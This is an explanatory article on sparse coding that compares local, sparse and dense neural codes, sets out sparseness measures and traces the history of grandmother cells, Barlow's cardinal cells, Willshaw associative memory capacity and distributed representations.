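# Sparse coding: between grandmother cells and fully distributed representation

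## Local, sparse and dense codes

In sparse coding, a network of neurons represents each item by activating a small subset of its neurons, and each neuron helps represent several items. Sparse coding is one answer to an old question in neuroscience about how many neurons stand for one face, word or place. Neurons signal mainly by firing brief electrical impulses, or spikes, and at any moment some neurons in a brain area fire fast while others are nearly silent. The neural code is the rule that links each item to a pattern of firing. The same question applies to artificial neural networks, which use computed numbers in place of firing rates. The word "unit" covers both biological and artificial neurons.

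Local and dense codes are the two extremes. In a local code, each item has one or more units that represent nothing else. If the item is as complex as a particular person, neuroscientists call such a unit a grandmother cell, meaning a neuron that fires for one's grandmother and nobody else. In a dense, or fully distributed, code, about half of the units are active for any item, and only the whole pattern identifies it.

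Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, illustrates the two extremes, local and dense codes, with examples from computers. The keys of a keyboard, leaving aside Shift and Control, form a local code because each key stands for one character. Inside the computer, the same characters are represented by ASCII codes, which are strings of seven binary digits. A is 1000001 and C is 1000011. Each digit is "on" in half of the ASCII characters, and no single digit identifies a letter.

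### How many items a code can distinguish

Suppose a network has 100 neurons, each either active or silent. If each item activates one neuron, the network can distinguish 100 items. If each item activates exactly two, it can distinguish 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950. With ten active neurons per item, the number is 100! / (10! × 90!), about 1.7 × 10^13. If any pattern can represent an item, the number is 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30.

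Much of the useful gain in capacity comes while codes are still sparse. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, estimate that about 40 binary neurons are enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own label. Forty binary neurons have roughly 10^12 possible patterns, and 100 neurons with ten active have more. A dense code on billions of neurons has more capacity than any animal could use.

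These numbers show only whether two items can have different patterns. The dense code is worse when a network has to store the patterns, learn from them or read them out. A receiving neuron needs only one connection to detect an item in a local code, but in a dense code it has to take the whole population into account. Földiák and Endres think a single neuron cannot do this once the population exceeds a few thousand. Dense patterns also do not combine well. Two keys held down together can still be read as two characters, but superimposing the ASCII codes for A (1000001) and B (1000010) gives 1000011, which is C. Földiák calls such false readings "ghost" items. Limits on storage also favour small active subsets, as the theory of associative memory showed from 1969 on. Besides its low capacity, the local code has the drawback that nothing a network learns about one item carries over to a similar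 one.

### Measuring sparseness

The simplest measure of sparseness is the activity ratio, the average fraction of units active at one time. For the 100 neurons, it is 0.01 with one active, 0.1 with ten active and about 0.5 for a dense code. Földiák and Endres point out that it never needs to exceed 0.5, because swapping "active" and "silent" throughout loses no information.

A sparse code and a local code can have the same low activity ratio, but only in the sparse code do the sets of active neurons overlap. If the 100 neurons are divided into ten separate groups of ten, each representing one item, the activity ratio is 0.1 and the code is local, with a capacity of ten items. If the sets of ten can overlap freely, the ratio is still 0.1, but the code is sparse and can represent 17 trillion items.

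Experimenters have rarely been able to record a whole population at once, so for decades they recorded one neuron at a time while showing an animal many stimuli. As a result, the field has two quantities with similar names. Population sparseness measures how few units respond to a given stimulus, while lifetime sparseness, or selectivity, measures how few stimuli a given unit responds to.

Real neurons also fire at graded rates, so a count of active cells needs a cut-off. A widely used measure that avoids one carries the names of Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. It is the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates:

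a = (Σrᵢ / n)² / (Σrᵢ² / n)

For population sparseness, the rᵢ are the rates of n neurons in response to one stimulus; for lifetime sparseness, they are the rates of one neuron in response to n stimuli. If four neurons fire at 12, 4, 0 and 0 spikes per second, their mean rate is 4, and its square is 16. The squared rates are 144, 16, 0 and 0, with a mean of 40, so a = 16/40 = 0.4. If only one of the four fired, a would be 0.25; if two fired equally, it would be 0.5; and if all four fired equally, it would be 1, the maximum. Low values mean a sparse code. Rolls and Tovee (1995) explain in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli* that for all-or-none neurons a is the fraction that are active, so a value of 0.2 means that 20% of the neurons fire.

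When firing rates are graded, a can no longer be read as the fraction of neurons that respond to a stimulus. Many cortical neurons fire at some background rate even without a stimulus. If four neurons have responses of 20, 0, 0 and 0 spikes per second, adding a background of 10 to each raises a from 0.25 to 0.75, although the stimulus still affects only one of them. Rolls and Tovee found this effect in neurons of the macaque temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces. Over 68 images, the average a was 0.65 from the raw rates and 0.33 after they subtracted the background. They gave more weight to the raw figure because a receiving neuron gets the absolute rate, including the background. Subtraction also gives a negative rate when a stimulus pushes a neuron below its background.

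Even a value of 0.5 need not mean that half the cells are on. Rolls (2017), in *Cortical coding*, notes that it is also the value for an exponential distribution of rates, in which low rates are common and high ones progressively rarer. (The mean square of an exponential distribution is twice the square of its mean.)

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, prefer to define a neuron's sparsity as the fraction of stimuli that drive it above a threshold. They warn that the Treves–Rolls value can mislead when a neuron has many weak responses and a few strong ones. If a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for one picture out of 100 and at 2 for each of the others, its threshold sparsity is 1%, but its Treves–Rolls value is about 0.60, mostly because of the 99 weak responses. A threshold suits this kind of neuron but works badly for some others. Magyar and Collins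 give the example of interneurons (cells that connect other neurons locally) in the zebra finch's song system, which fire fast through much of the song at varying levels. Large departures from their average rate are rare, so a threshold could make them look extremely selective.

Some papers reverse the scale. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, used S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n), which is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The four neurons with a = 0.4 have S = 0.8. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* (2026) applies this formula to both kinds of sparseness, over the odours for one cell and over the cells for one odour. Comparing a "sparseness of 0.8" from one laboratory with a "sparseness of 0.4" from another requires checking the formula first and then the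 stimuli, since Rolls stresses that the values depend strongly on the set shown.

### When population and lifetime sparseness come apart

One kind of sparseness does not necessarily imply the other. The table gives the firing rates of four imaginary neurons in response to four pictures, with the Treves–Rolls value for each row and column.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | a across neurons |
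|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| House | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Tree | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Hand | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| **a across pictures** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Each picture produces a fairly sparse pattern, with one neuron firing much more than the rest. Yet no neuron is selective, and the activity carries no information about which picture is on the screen. If the table's rows and columns are swapped, every neuron fires at 9 for the face and at 1 for everything else. Each neuron is now selective (0.43), but the population response to any one picture is flat (1). Földiák and Endres use perfectly correlated units of this sort to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse code. They therefore add a second requirement, that one can reconstruct the item from the activity.

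The two averages must agree when responses are all-or-none and the measure is a plain count. Each average is then the number of active entries in the table divided by the total number of entries. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of sparseness in the same neurons of the macaque visual cortex, counting a response as strong when it passed half of the neuron's peak. In one monkey, an image strongly drove 0.49% of the neurons on average, and a neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images on average. These figures had to match because both count the same threshold crossings.

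For graded firing rates, Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, treat sparseness across stimuli and sparseness across neurons as equivalent, provided that the stimuli together activate neurons evenly across the network. Rolls later found that the two values were close in several brain areas. For neurons in the macaque hippocampus that respond to places in view, sparseness was 0.34 across places and 0.33 across neurons. He takes this similarity as a sign that different neurons have largely uncorrelated response profiles.

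Even use of units matters in artificial codes too. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, consider codes in which exactly k units are active for every input. The Treves–Rolls value is then the same whether the network spreads its activity over all the units or reuses the same k. They propose instead to compute the entropy −Σ q log q, where q is each unit's share of all the activity in a dataset, and divide it by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of units. For 100 units with ten active, this gives 1 if all the units are used equally and 0.5 if the same ten are active for every input, in which case the code cannot distinguish one input from another.

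### Local relative to what?

All of this assumes we know what the items are. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave what became the standard definitions in *Distributed Representations* (1986). A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. Both definitions describe a relation between units and entities, so changing the entities can change whether a representation counts as local or distributed, even if the units stay the same.

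Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what is being represented. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with the interactive activation model, a 1981 simulation of how people recognise printed words. It has units for the strokes of letters, for each letter in each of four positions, and for whole words. The word "time" activates four letter units, including the one for T in first position. That unit is local for letters but part of a distributed code for words, since "time" needs all four letter units and "tide" and "tame" use the same T unit. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare "distributed" with "moving", another term that needs a point of reference. Földiák and Endres similarly observe that a network could encode each object in a visual scene locally while the scene as a whole has a distributed code.

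*Localist models in psychology*, which supports the localist side, also defines a local code in terms of a class of entities, such as words or faces. The code must cover every familiar member of the class, and the definition does not allow for "semi-localist" codes. One neuron that fires for one face is therefore not enough to make the code for faces local.

An observer cannot always tell a local code from a distributed one by its activity. In the interactive activation model, the input "blur" strongly activates its own word unit but also partly activates the unit for "blue". Several units are active for one word, and each is at least a little active for several words, much as in a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues had already conceded that local units which pass activity to their neighbours are hard to distinguish from distributed ones.

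The vocabulary causes confusion because so much depends on unstated reference points. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called the two terms a poor description of neural coding and asked for a better taxonomy. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on artificial vision networks, still equates sparse coding with the "Grandmother Cell" theory and contrasts it with distributed coding. By the standard definitions, however, a sparse code is a type of distributed code, while grandmother cells belong to a local code.

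### How many units, and what they have in common

Sparseness measures don't take into account what the items are, so shuffling the names of the pictures leaves every value the same. Plaut and McClelland therefore separate sparsity from what they call perplexity, the degree to which the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. The two can vary independently. In the rodent hippocampus, where activity is sparse, the same neuron can fire at quite different places in two very similar environments. Conversely, a unit that fires for every living thing might be active for half the items in a test, but those items would be clearly related.

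In Földiák's view, what the units stand for matters much more than how many are active. He compares two codes of equal sparseness. In the first, each item gets a random subset of the units. In the second, each unit stands for a meaningful property, and an item activates the units for the properties it has. Suppose there are ten units, with two active per item. A random code might give the lion units 2 and 7, the tiger 4 and 9, and the teacup 2 and 5. The lion then shares a unit with the teacup but none with the tiger. A code by properties might give the lion "big cat" and "mane", and the tiger "big cat" and "stripes". Both codes have an activity ratio of 0.2 and identify the animal, but only the second code's overlap reflects a real likeness. An animal that has learned to run from lions through the "big cat" unit will therefore also run from the first tiger it meets.

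## Grandmother cells and Barlow's few active neurons, 1890 to 1972

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James wondered how separate events in many brain cells could add up to one experience. He considered the possibility of a "pontifical" cell, to which consciousness belongs and which all the other cells influence. The physiologist Charles Sherrington took up the phrase in *Man on His Nature* (1940) but rejected the idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell" (Gross, 2002, *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*).

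James's cell would take part in every experience, whereas a grandmother cell would be silent nearly all the time. Edwards (2016) notes in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* that writers have used "pontifical" both for a cell that has all of a person's experiences and for a cell that recognises one kind of thing, such as a dog. Arguments against a single seat of consciousness therefore do not count against a cell that recognises dogs.

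### Lashley, Hebb and the case for many cells

From the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley searched for where rats store what they learn. He trained rats to run mazes, removed parts of the cortex and tested them again. The more cortex he removed, the worse they performed, and the location of the damage mattered much less. Lashley concluded that the cortex stores memories diffusely and that the same neurons serve many of them. However, a maze is a weak test of the single-cell idea. A rat can find its way by sight, touch or smell, so it can compensate for losing one of these senses. Its memories would also survive small lesions if it had many scattered copies of each dedicated cell.

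Donald Hebb, a former student of Lashley's, proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that a group of neurons, or "cell assembly", represents each familiar thing. When one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Neurons that an object often excites together therefore come to excite one another, and later some of them can set off the rest. One neuron can belong to several assemblies. Hebb's theory conflicts with the idea that each thing has its own dedicated cell, but it does not specify how large an assembly has to be. If each assembly took a few neurons in a thousand, the code would be sparse.

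### Konorski's gnostic units

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967) that single neurons, not assemblies, represent the things that people and animals recognise. He called these neurons gnostic units, from the Greek for knowledge. He proposed that units for one category, such as faces or hands, lie together in a "gnostic field", and he assumed that each perception has several units.

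Gross traces the proposal to three bodies of evidence. The most important was David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of the cat. Mollon (1977) describes their scheme in *Neural Analysis*, a chapter of *The Perceptual World*. Cells on the way to the cortex respond to small spots of light. A "simple" cell in the cortex adds up the signals from a row of these cells, so it responds to a line at one angle and in one position. A "complex" cell takes its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle, and responds to a line at that angle anywhere within a larger region. "Hypercomplex" cells also require the line to stop at a certain length. Konorski supposed that more steps of this kind would lead to cells that respond to whole objects.

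By 1977 the lower steps of the hierarchy were already in doubt. Some complex cells respond sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, so simple cells cannot be triggering those responses. Mollon left open whether the hierarchy was wrong in principle or only in detail.

Konorski's other evidence came from brain damage. Monkeys with lesions of the inferior temporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe, had trouble telling objects apart by sight. Some people with brain damage can still see but no longer recognise one category of thing, such as faces. These cases support gnostic fields better than gnostic units. If a patient cannot recognise any face, the damaged area was needed for faces, but the loss does not show whether each face had its own cells there.

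### Lettvin's grandmother

Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students a similar idea as a joke, without knowing of Konorski's theory. In his story, the neurosurgeon Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate, but not who cooked them. Akakhievitch then turns to "grandmother cells". Gross dates the story to 1967 in one place and to about 1969 in another. The later date fits better, since Roth's novel came out in 1969.

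Lettvin's cells thus respond only to one person, however that person appears, and there are thousands of them. The name spread faster than these details. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, complains that scientists never settled whether a grandmother cell responds to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether a voice or a smell would also make it fire. Later supporters of local codes defined the cell more strictly. One definition, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires that the cell not directly help to represent anything else.

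### Hand cells and face cells

Charles Gross and colleagues, also at MIT, brought experimental evidence to the question. In papers published in 1969 and 1972, they described neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands or faces. One neuron responded best to a cutout silhouette of a monkey's hand held against a lit background. Gross later thought that Konorski's book and local talk about grandmother cells had prepared the group to notice such responses. Konorski took these responses as confirmation of gnostic units.

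Mollon was not convinced, because an experimenter can test a neuron with only a limited number of stimuli, and an untested stimulus might drive it just as well. The hand silhouette also closely resembled the regular gratings that drive cells in primary visual areas. In research on hearing, Funkenstein and colleagues had reported in 1971 that some neurons in squirrel monkeys seemed specific to one class of the monkeys' calls, but a more thorough study in 1973 found that most such neurons responded to more than one class.

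The face cells held up better, and several laboratories replicated them from the early 1980s. Even the most selective ones, however, usually fired at least weakly to a variety of faces. Gross concluded that a specialised ensemble probably represents each face, and suggested why monkeys have many more face cells than banana cells. A monkey has to tell individual faces apart, although faces are very alike, but it rarely matters which banana it is looking at. (Neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person came later.)

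### Barlow's recoding hypothesis

The British physiologist Horace Barlow came to the idea of small numbers of active neurons by a different route. In 1953 he described cells in the frog's retina that respond best to small moving objects, and suggested that they act as fly detectors. In a 2006 interview with Husbands (*An Interview with Horace Barlow*), he credited researchers of animal behaviour, who had explained simple reactions by crude discriminations early in the sensory pathways.

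Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, then asked what the relays between the sense organs and the cortex are for. His main hypothesis was that they recode messages to remove redundancy, the part of a channel's capacity that the message does not need. A morning newspaper, for example, leaves out that the sun set last night because readers already assume it did.

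To make the problem simple enough to calculate, Barlow assumed that a nerve fibre either carries an impulse or does not in each short interval, and that there is no noise. The numbers of fibres and intervals are fixed, so a relay can reduce redundancy only by using fewer impulses. It should therefore use the fewest impulses for the most common inputs.

Suppose fibres A and B enter a relay and fibres X and Y leave it. Both inputs are usually silent, and B rarely fires without A. The percentages below are invented, but the code follows Barlow's rule.

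| Input | Share of intervals | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A and B | 12% | 2 | X | 1 |
| A alone | 7% | 1 | Y | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

Over 100 intervals the input uses 32 impulses and the output 21, yet each output identifies its input. Of the 24 ways to match the four inputs to the four outputs, Barlow's rule allows two, which differ only in swapping X and Y. In the code above, X fires whenever B does, and Y fires whenever exactly one of A and B fires. An observer who looked at A or B alone could not work out what Y stands for. Barlow expected a series of such relays to produce neurons that each signal a complex feature of the world.

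With more fibres, a code can distinguish about the same number of inputs using fewer impulses. Ten fibres can distinguish 1,024 inputs if they use every pattern, with an average of five impulses per input. Forty-six fibres can distinguish 1,035 inputs with two impulses each, and 1,000 fibres can distinguish 1,000 inputs with one. The sensory areas of the cortex have far more cells than incoming fibres, so Barlow thought activity there could be very low.

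Barlow suggested, in speculations offered "for entertainment only", that a single neuron might be active at any one instant. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000. If the brain instead had a vocabulary of a million cells and one fired every tenth of a second, each cell would fire about once a day. If all choices were equally likely, the writer would convey about 53 bits per second and the cells about 199.

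The argument for so little activity assumes that a relay saves impulses. If it could save fibres instead, removing redundancy would lead to the ten-fibre code, which is dense. Barlow knew that he had also left out noise, which matters because a message that consists of one impulse is lost if that impulse fails.

### The neuron doctrine of 1972

Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) set out five propositions, which he called "dogmas". Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces them, and in paraphrase they are:

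1. To understand how the nervous system works, one has to look at interactions between individual cells.
2. Sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, to redundant patterns in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. Each stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word.
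5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

In the second proposition, Barlow kept the principle of economy from 1961, but in the fourth he no longer reduced the active neurons to one. He thought a single cell could not represent the many aspects of something a person sees. He replaced the pontifical cell with "cardinal" cells, because the church has one pope but many cardinals. By Edwards's account, Barlow suggested that perhaps a thousand of them represent a grandmother. Each would stand for an aspect of her, such as her mouth or nose, and would also help represent other people, as a word appears in many sentences. If a thousand of the million cells in Barlow's earlier calculation were active, the activity ratio would be 0.001.

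This is a sparse code for people, although a cardinal cell might be a local code for a certain kind of nose. Sejnowski (2021), in the obituary *Horace Barlow*, describes cardinal cells as a distributed representation and counts Barlow as an opponent of grandmother cells. Mollon, however, writing five years after the doctrine appeared, treated "cardinal cell" as another name for a gnostic unit. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* also cites the 1972 paper in discussing grandmother cells, yet the passage it quotes attributes perception to "a rather small number of neurons" in a mostly silent population. The confusion is understandable, because Barlow did assign individual meanings to single neurons and in 1961 had considered the idea of one active cell.

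The vision scientist David Marr objected to the emphasis on cells. He agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the neurons' activity, but thought that describing neurons leaves out what their computation is for. Edwards argues that if a thousand cells each signal one feature of a grandmother, some later neuron has to receive all those signals before the animal can react to her as its grandmother. But many later neurons could receive them in parallel, and Edwards leaves open whether any would fire only for her.

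### Too few cells, dying cells and strangers

The most common objection to one cell per object is that the brain would run out of cells. Whether it would depends on what counts as an object. Suppose a person knows 10,000 kinds of thing, each appearing in 10 colours, 100 positions, 10 distances and 10 directions of movement. A cell for every combination would take a billion cells, and a cell for every pair of combinations would take far more than any brain has. Separate cells for each thing, colour, position, distance and direction would total only 10,130. Even 100,000 familiar things with 18,000 cells each, as in Lettvin's story, would take 1.8 billion cells, and the human cortex has more than ten billion.

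Mollon saw a bigger problem with grandmother cells than the number required. A cell that responds only to yellow Volkswagens moving left three metres away would not explain how people recognise a Volkswagen of any colour. But if the cell ignores colour, the brain has to link the car to its colour some other way. When a yellow Volkswagen passes a silver Citroën, the cells for both cars and both colours are active, which doesn't indicate which car is yellow. Distributed codes also have this problem of matching features to objects.

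Mollon thought the brain only partly separates such properties, and cited an illusion as evidence. After people look for a while at green bars tilted right and red bars tilted left, black and white bars tilted right look pink. One explanation is that some neurons respond to specific combinations of colour and angle, and that looking at the green bars makes the neurons for "green and tilted right" less responsive.

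Another objection is that the death of one cell would wipe out the memory of one's grandmother. Having copies of the cell would protect against this. If each cell had a one in ten chance of dying, a person with one cell per acquaintance would forget a tenth of their acquaintances. With ten copies, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion, provided the cells died independently. A stroke kills neighbouring cells together, so the copies would have to be spread out. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and treats this as evidence against grandmother cells. It is good evidence against single cells without copies, but if the copies are scattered among cells for other things, damage would hardly ever remove all the cells for one object without also removing cells for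 others.

New things are harder for a local code to represent, because nobody has a cell for a stranger. The brain could keep spare cells and assign one when the stranger becomes familiar, and Edwards points out that cells must receive signals about many animals if they are to learn new ones. Until it does, though, the stranger has no separate representation. This is a particular problem for Konorski, who held that only the gnostic unit at the top of a hierarchy sends signals to the rest of the brain. The cells for similar-looking people might respond weakly to the stranger, but then several cells would represent one face, and each would help represent a face other than its own. Barlow's cardinal cells avoid this problem because a stranger's face activates a new combination of cells that already respond to certain noses and mouths.

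## Memory capacity and distributed representations, 1969 to 1991

Hebb's cell assemblies and Barlow's thousand cardinal cells were guesses about how many neurons represent one thing. Memory researchers at the University of Edinburgh offered a way to calculate a suitable number for associative recall, in which one pattern of activity brings back another that once occurred with it, as a face brings back a name.

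In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) responded to the suggestion that the brain stores memories as a hologram stores a scene. Every point of a hologram records something about the whole scene, so any part of the hologram can show all of it. Willshaw and his colleagues wanted a simpler device with the same advantage, built from parts that resemble neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons).

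### The Willshaw network

The network has N input neurons and N output neurons, each either active or silent. Each input connects to each output through one synapse, and all N² synapses start switched off.

1. To store a pair of patterns, an outside signal activates k inputs and k outputs at the same time. Every synapse between an active input and an active output switches on. If it is already on, it stays on.
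2. To recall the output pattern, the outside signal activates only the k inputs.
3. Each output neuron counts the active inputs that reach it through "on" synapses. It fires if the count reaches a threshold of k.

The correct outputs always fire, because storing the pair switched on all k of the synapses they need. A wrong output fires only if other pairs happen to have switched on all k of its synapses from the same inputs. Willshaw and colleagues gave an example with eight inputs, eight outputs and four stored pairs:

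| Active inputs | Stored outputs | Recalled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

The only mistake is output 3 in the top row. The third pair connected it to input 2, and the fourth pair connected it to inputs 1 and 3. By this point 32 of the 64 synapses are on.

### How many pairs fit

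Storing one pair switches on k² of the N² synapses. After P random pairs, the chance that a given synapse is still off is about exp(−Pk²/N²), so the fraction that are on is

p = 1 − exp(−Pk²/N²)

A wrong output fires with probability p^k. There are about N wrong outputs, so one recall produces about N × p^k false units. If we accept one false unit per recall, then N × p^k = 1, which means p = N^(−1/k). Putting this into the equation for p and solving for P gives the number of pairs:

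P = −ln(1 − N^(−1/k)) × N²/k²

The table shows the results for N = 1,000. The last column is the number of pairs times the information needed to specify one output pattern, which is log₂ of the number of ways to choose k neurons from 1,000.

| Active neurons, k | Synapses on | Pairs stored | Information stored (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 18% | 12,200 | 430,000 |
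| 10 | 50% | 7,000 | 540,000 |
| 100 | 93% | 270 | 126,000 |
| 500 | 98.6% | 17 | 17,000 |

When each pattern has only one active neuron, almost all the synapses stay unused. With 500 active neurons per pattern, storing a few pairs of patterns switches on nearly every synapse, and the network can no longer distinguish old cues. The number of pairs the network can store peaks when k, the number of active neurons per pattern, is 4. But a pattern of ten active neurons carries more than twice as much information as a pattern of four, so the total information stored peaks at a higher k.

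Willshaw and colleagues calculated the maximum information a large network can store. A network of N units storing P patterns, each with k active units, holds roughly P × k × ln N natural units of information (one unit is about 1.44 bits). This simplifies to N² × ln p × ln(1 − p), where p is the fraction of synapses that are on, and is largest when p is one half. At that point k = log₂ N, about 10 for a network of 1,000 units, and each synapse stores 0.69 bits. An ordinary computer memory stores one bit per switch but cannot look anything up by association.

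### Where the assumptions strain

The formula assumes that every pattern is a random set of neurons. Patterns representing real things overlap more than random ones because similar things share properties, and the extra overlap causes more false units. One remedy is to recode the input before storing it. In *Sparse coding generates efficient representations for autoassociative memories*, Zhao, Yun and colleagues put a layer that learns a sparse code for natural scenes in front of the memory.

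The effect of one false unit per recall also depends on k. One false unit hardly matters beside 500 correct ones, but at k = 1 it is as prominent as the right answer. A local code can avoid this problem by giving each item its own input and output, and it then stores exactly 1,000 pairs without error.

The formula overestimates the capacity of dense codes. It treats the synapses onto an output neuron as independent, but a neuron that was active in many stored patterns has more of its synapses on than average and is more likely to fire wrongly. Accounting for this makes little difference at k = 10 but lowers the capacity from 17 pairs to about nine at k = 500.

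The calculation also assumes complete cues and intact synapses. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) includes calculations, made with Longuet-Higgins, for partial cues and damaged synapses. An intact network with a million inputs and a million outputs works best with 20 active neurons per pattern and stores about 1.7 billion pairs. If half the "on" synapses fail at random, the network can still recall accurately, but it needs 84 active neurons per pattern and a threshold of about a third of that number, and it can store only 39 million pairs. The same figures apply if the synapses are intact and half the cue is missing. Protecting against damage therefore requires somewhat larger patterns than maximizing storage does, though 84 active neurons in a million is still very sparse.

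If the network stores too many pairs, recall deteriorates quickly for all of them. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins considered switching off a few random synapses each time a new pair arrives. Old memories then fade gradually, and the network can keep learning indefinitely.

David Marr proposed a similar design slightly earlier in 1969 for the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. In his theory, each Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's output neuron, receives signals from hundreds of thousands of fibres and learns which patterns to respond to.

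### The 1986 case for distributed representation

The Edinburgh work valued overlap between patterns mainly because it saves synapses. Hinton and colleagues argued in 1986 that overlap is useful in itself, because it lets a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things. If people learn that chimpanzees like onions, they will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four units represent each ape, two shared by all apes and two specific to the species. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adds 1 to the connection from each active unit to a "likes onions" unit. The chimpanzee pattern now gives that unit a total input of 4, and the gorilla and gibbon patterns each give 2. If the network then learns that gibbons do not like onions, it can subtract 0.5 from each of the gibbon's four connections. The gibbon's total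 falls to 0, the gorilla's to 1 and the chimpanzee's to 3. Learning that more apes dislike onions would shift the knowledge further from the shared units to the chimpanzee's own.

A local code does not by itself apply what is learned about chimpanzees to gorillas, since strengthening the chimpanzee unit's connections leaves the gorilla unit's unchanged. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that localist models can add a process that spreads activity from one unit to units for similar things.

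Their chapter also argues that new concepts are hard to add to a local code because each one needs a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is only one in a million. Localist designs can avoid this problem with chains of intermediate units, but they then have to dedicate several units to each link. A distributed code can represent the new concept as a new pattern over existing units.

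#### Coarse coding

Distributed codes can also be more precise than local ones. Suppose 10,000 units represent the position of a dot in a square. A local code divides the square into a grid of 100 by 100 zones and gives each zone a unit. As the dot moves from one side to the other, the code takes 100 different values.

In coarse coding, each unit instead responds anywhere within a large circle, and the circles overlap. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a circle. If the circles have a radius of one tenth of the square's side, a straight path across the square passes through about 2,000 circles, so the code changes about 4,000 times. The set of active units therefore locates the dot much more precisely than any single unit does. About 314 units are active at a time, an activity ratio of 0.03.

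For n units with zones of radius r in a space of d dimensions, the accuracy of the code is proportional to n × r^(d−1). Hinton and colleagues give the example of an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius makes its code 32 times as accurate.

The gain from coarse coding depends on few dots being present at once. Two dots inside the same circles blur together, so the circles should be no wider than the usual distance between dots. Nearby positions also activate nearly the same units, so coarse coding suits only tasks in which those positions call for similar responses.

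#### Damage

To test the effects of damage, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to meanings. It had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for elements of meaning. Each intermediate unit helped represent many words. After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

Hinton and colleagues then removed single intermediate units and ran 10,000 tests. The network made 140 errors, typically spread over several words. If each word had had its own intermediate unit, removing one would have wiped out one word and left the other 19 untouched. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. They compared this with deep dyslexia, a condition caused by brain damage in which a person may read "peach" aloud as "apricot".

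In another test, Hinton and colleagues added random noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network. It relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. Words left out of the retraining also improved, although the pairings of words and meanings were random. Every connection helped store every word, so repairing the connections for some words partly repaired them for the rest. A network with separate units for each word would not recover the omitted words, so they proposed this kind of recovery as a test for distributed codes.

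### Interference and simultaneous items

The overlap that lets knowledge about chimpanzees extend to gorillas is harmful when the facts are unrelated, because learning one fact then disturbs others. This interference seems to rule out distributed codes for arbitrary pairings, such as the link between a word's spelling and its meaning.

Hinton and colleagues calculated that a network can link words to meanings with few errors through intermediate units that each respond to many words, but only if the meanings are sparse. Their design was much like Willshaw's. Suppose each word activates ten intermediate units and each unit responds to 40 words, so that there are four times as many words as units. An element of meaning becomes active only if all ten units support it. If each element belongs to 1% of words, a wrong element becomes active with probability (1 − 0.99³⁹)¹⁰, or about one in 80,000.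 If each element belongs to 10% of words, the probability is about 0.85 and the scheme fails.

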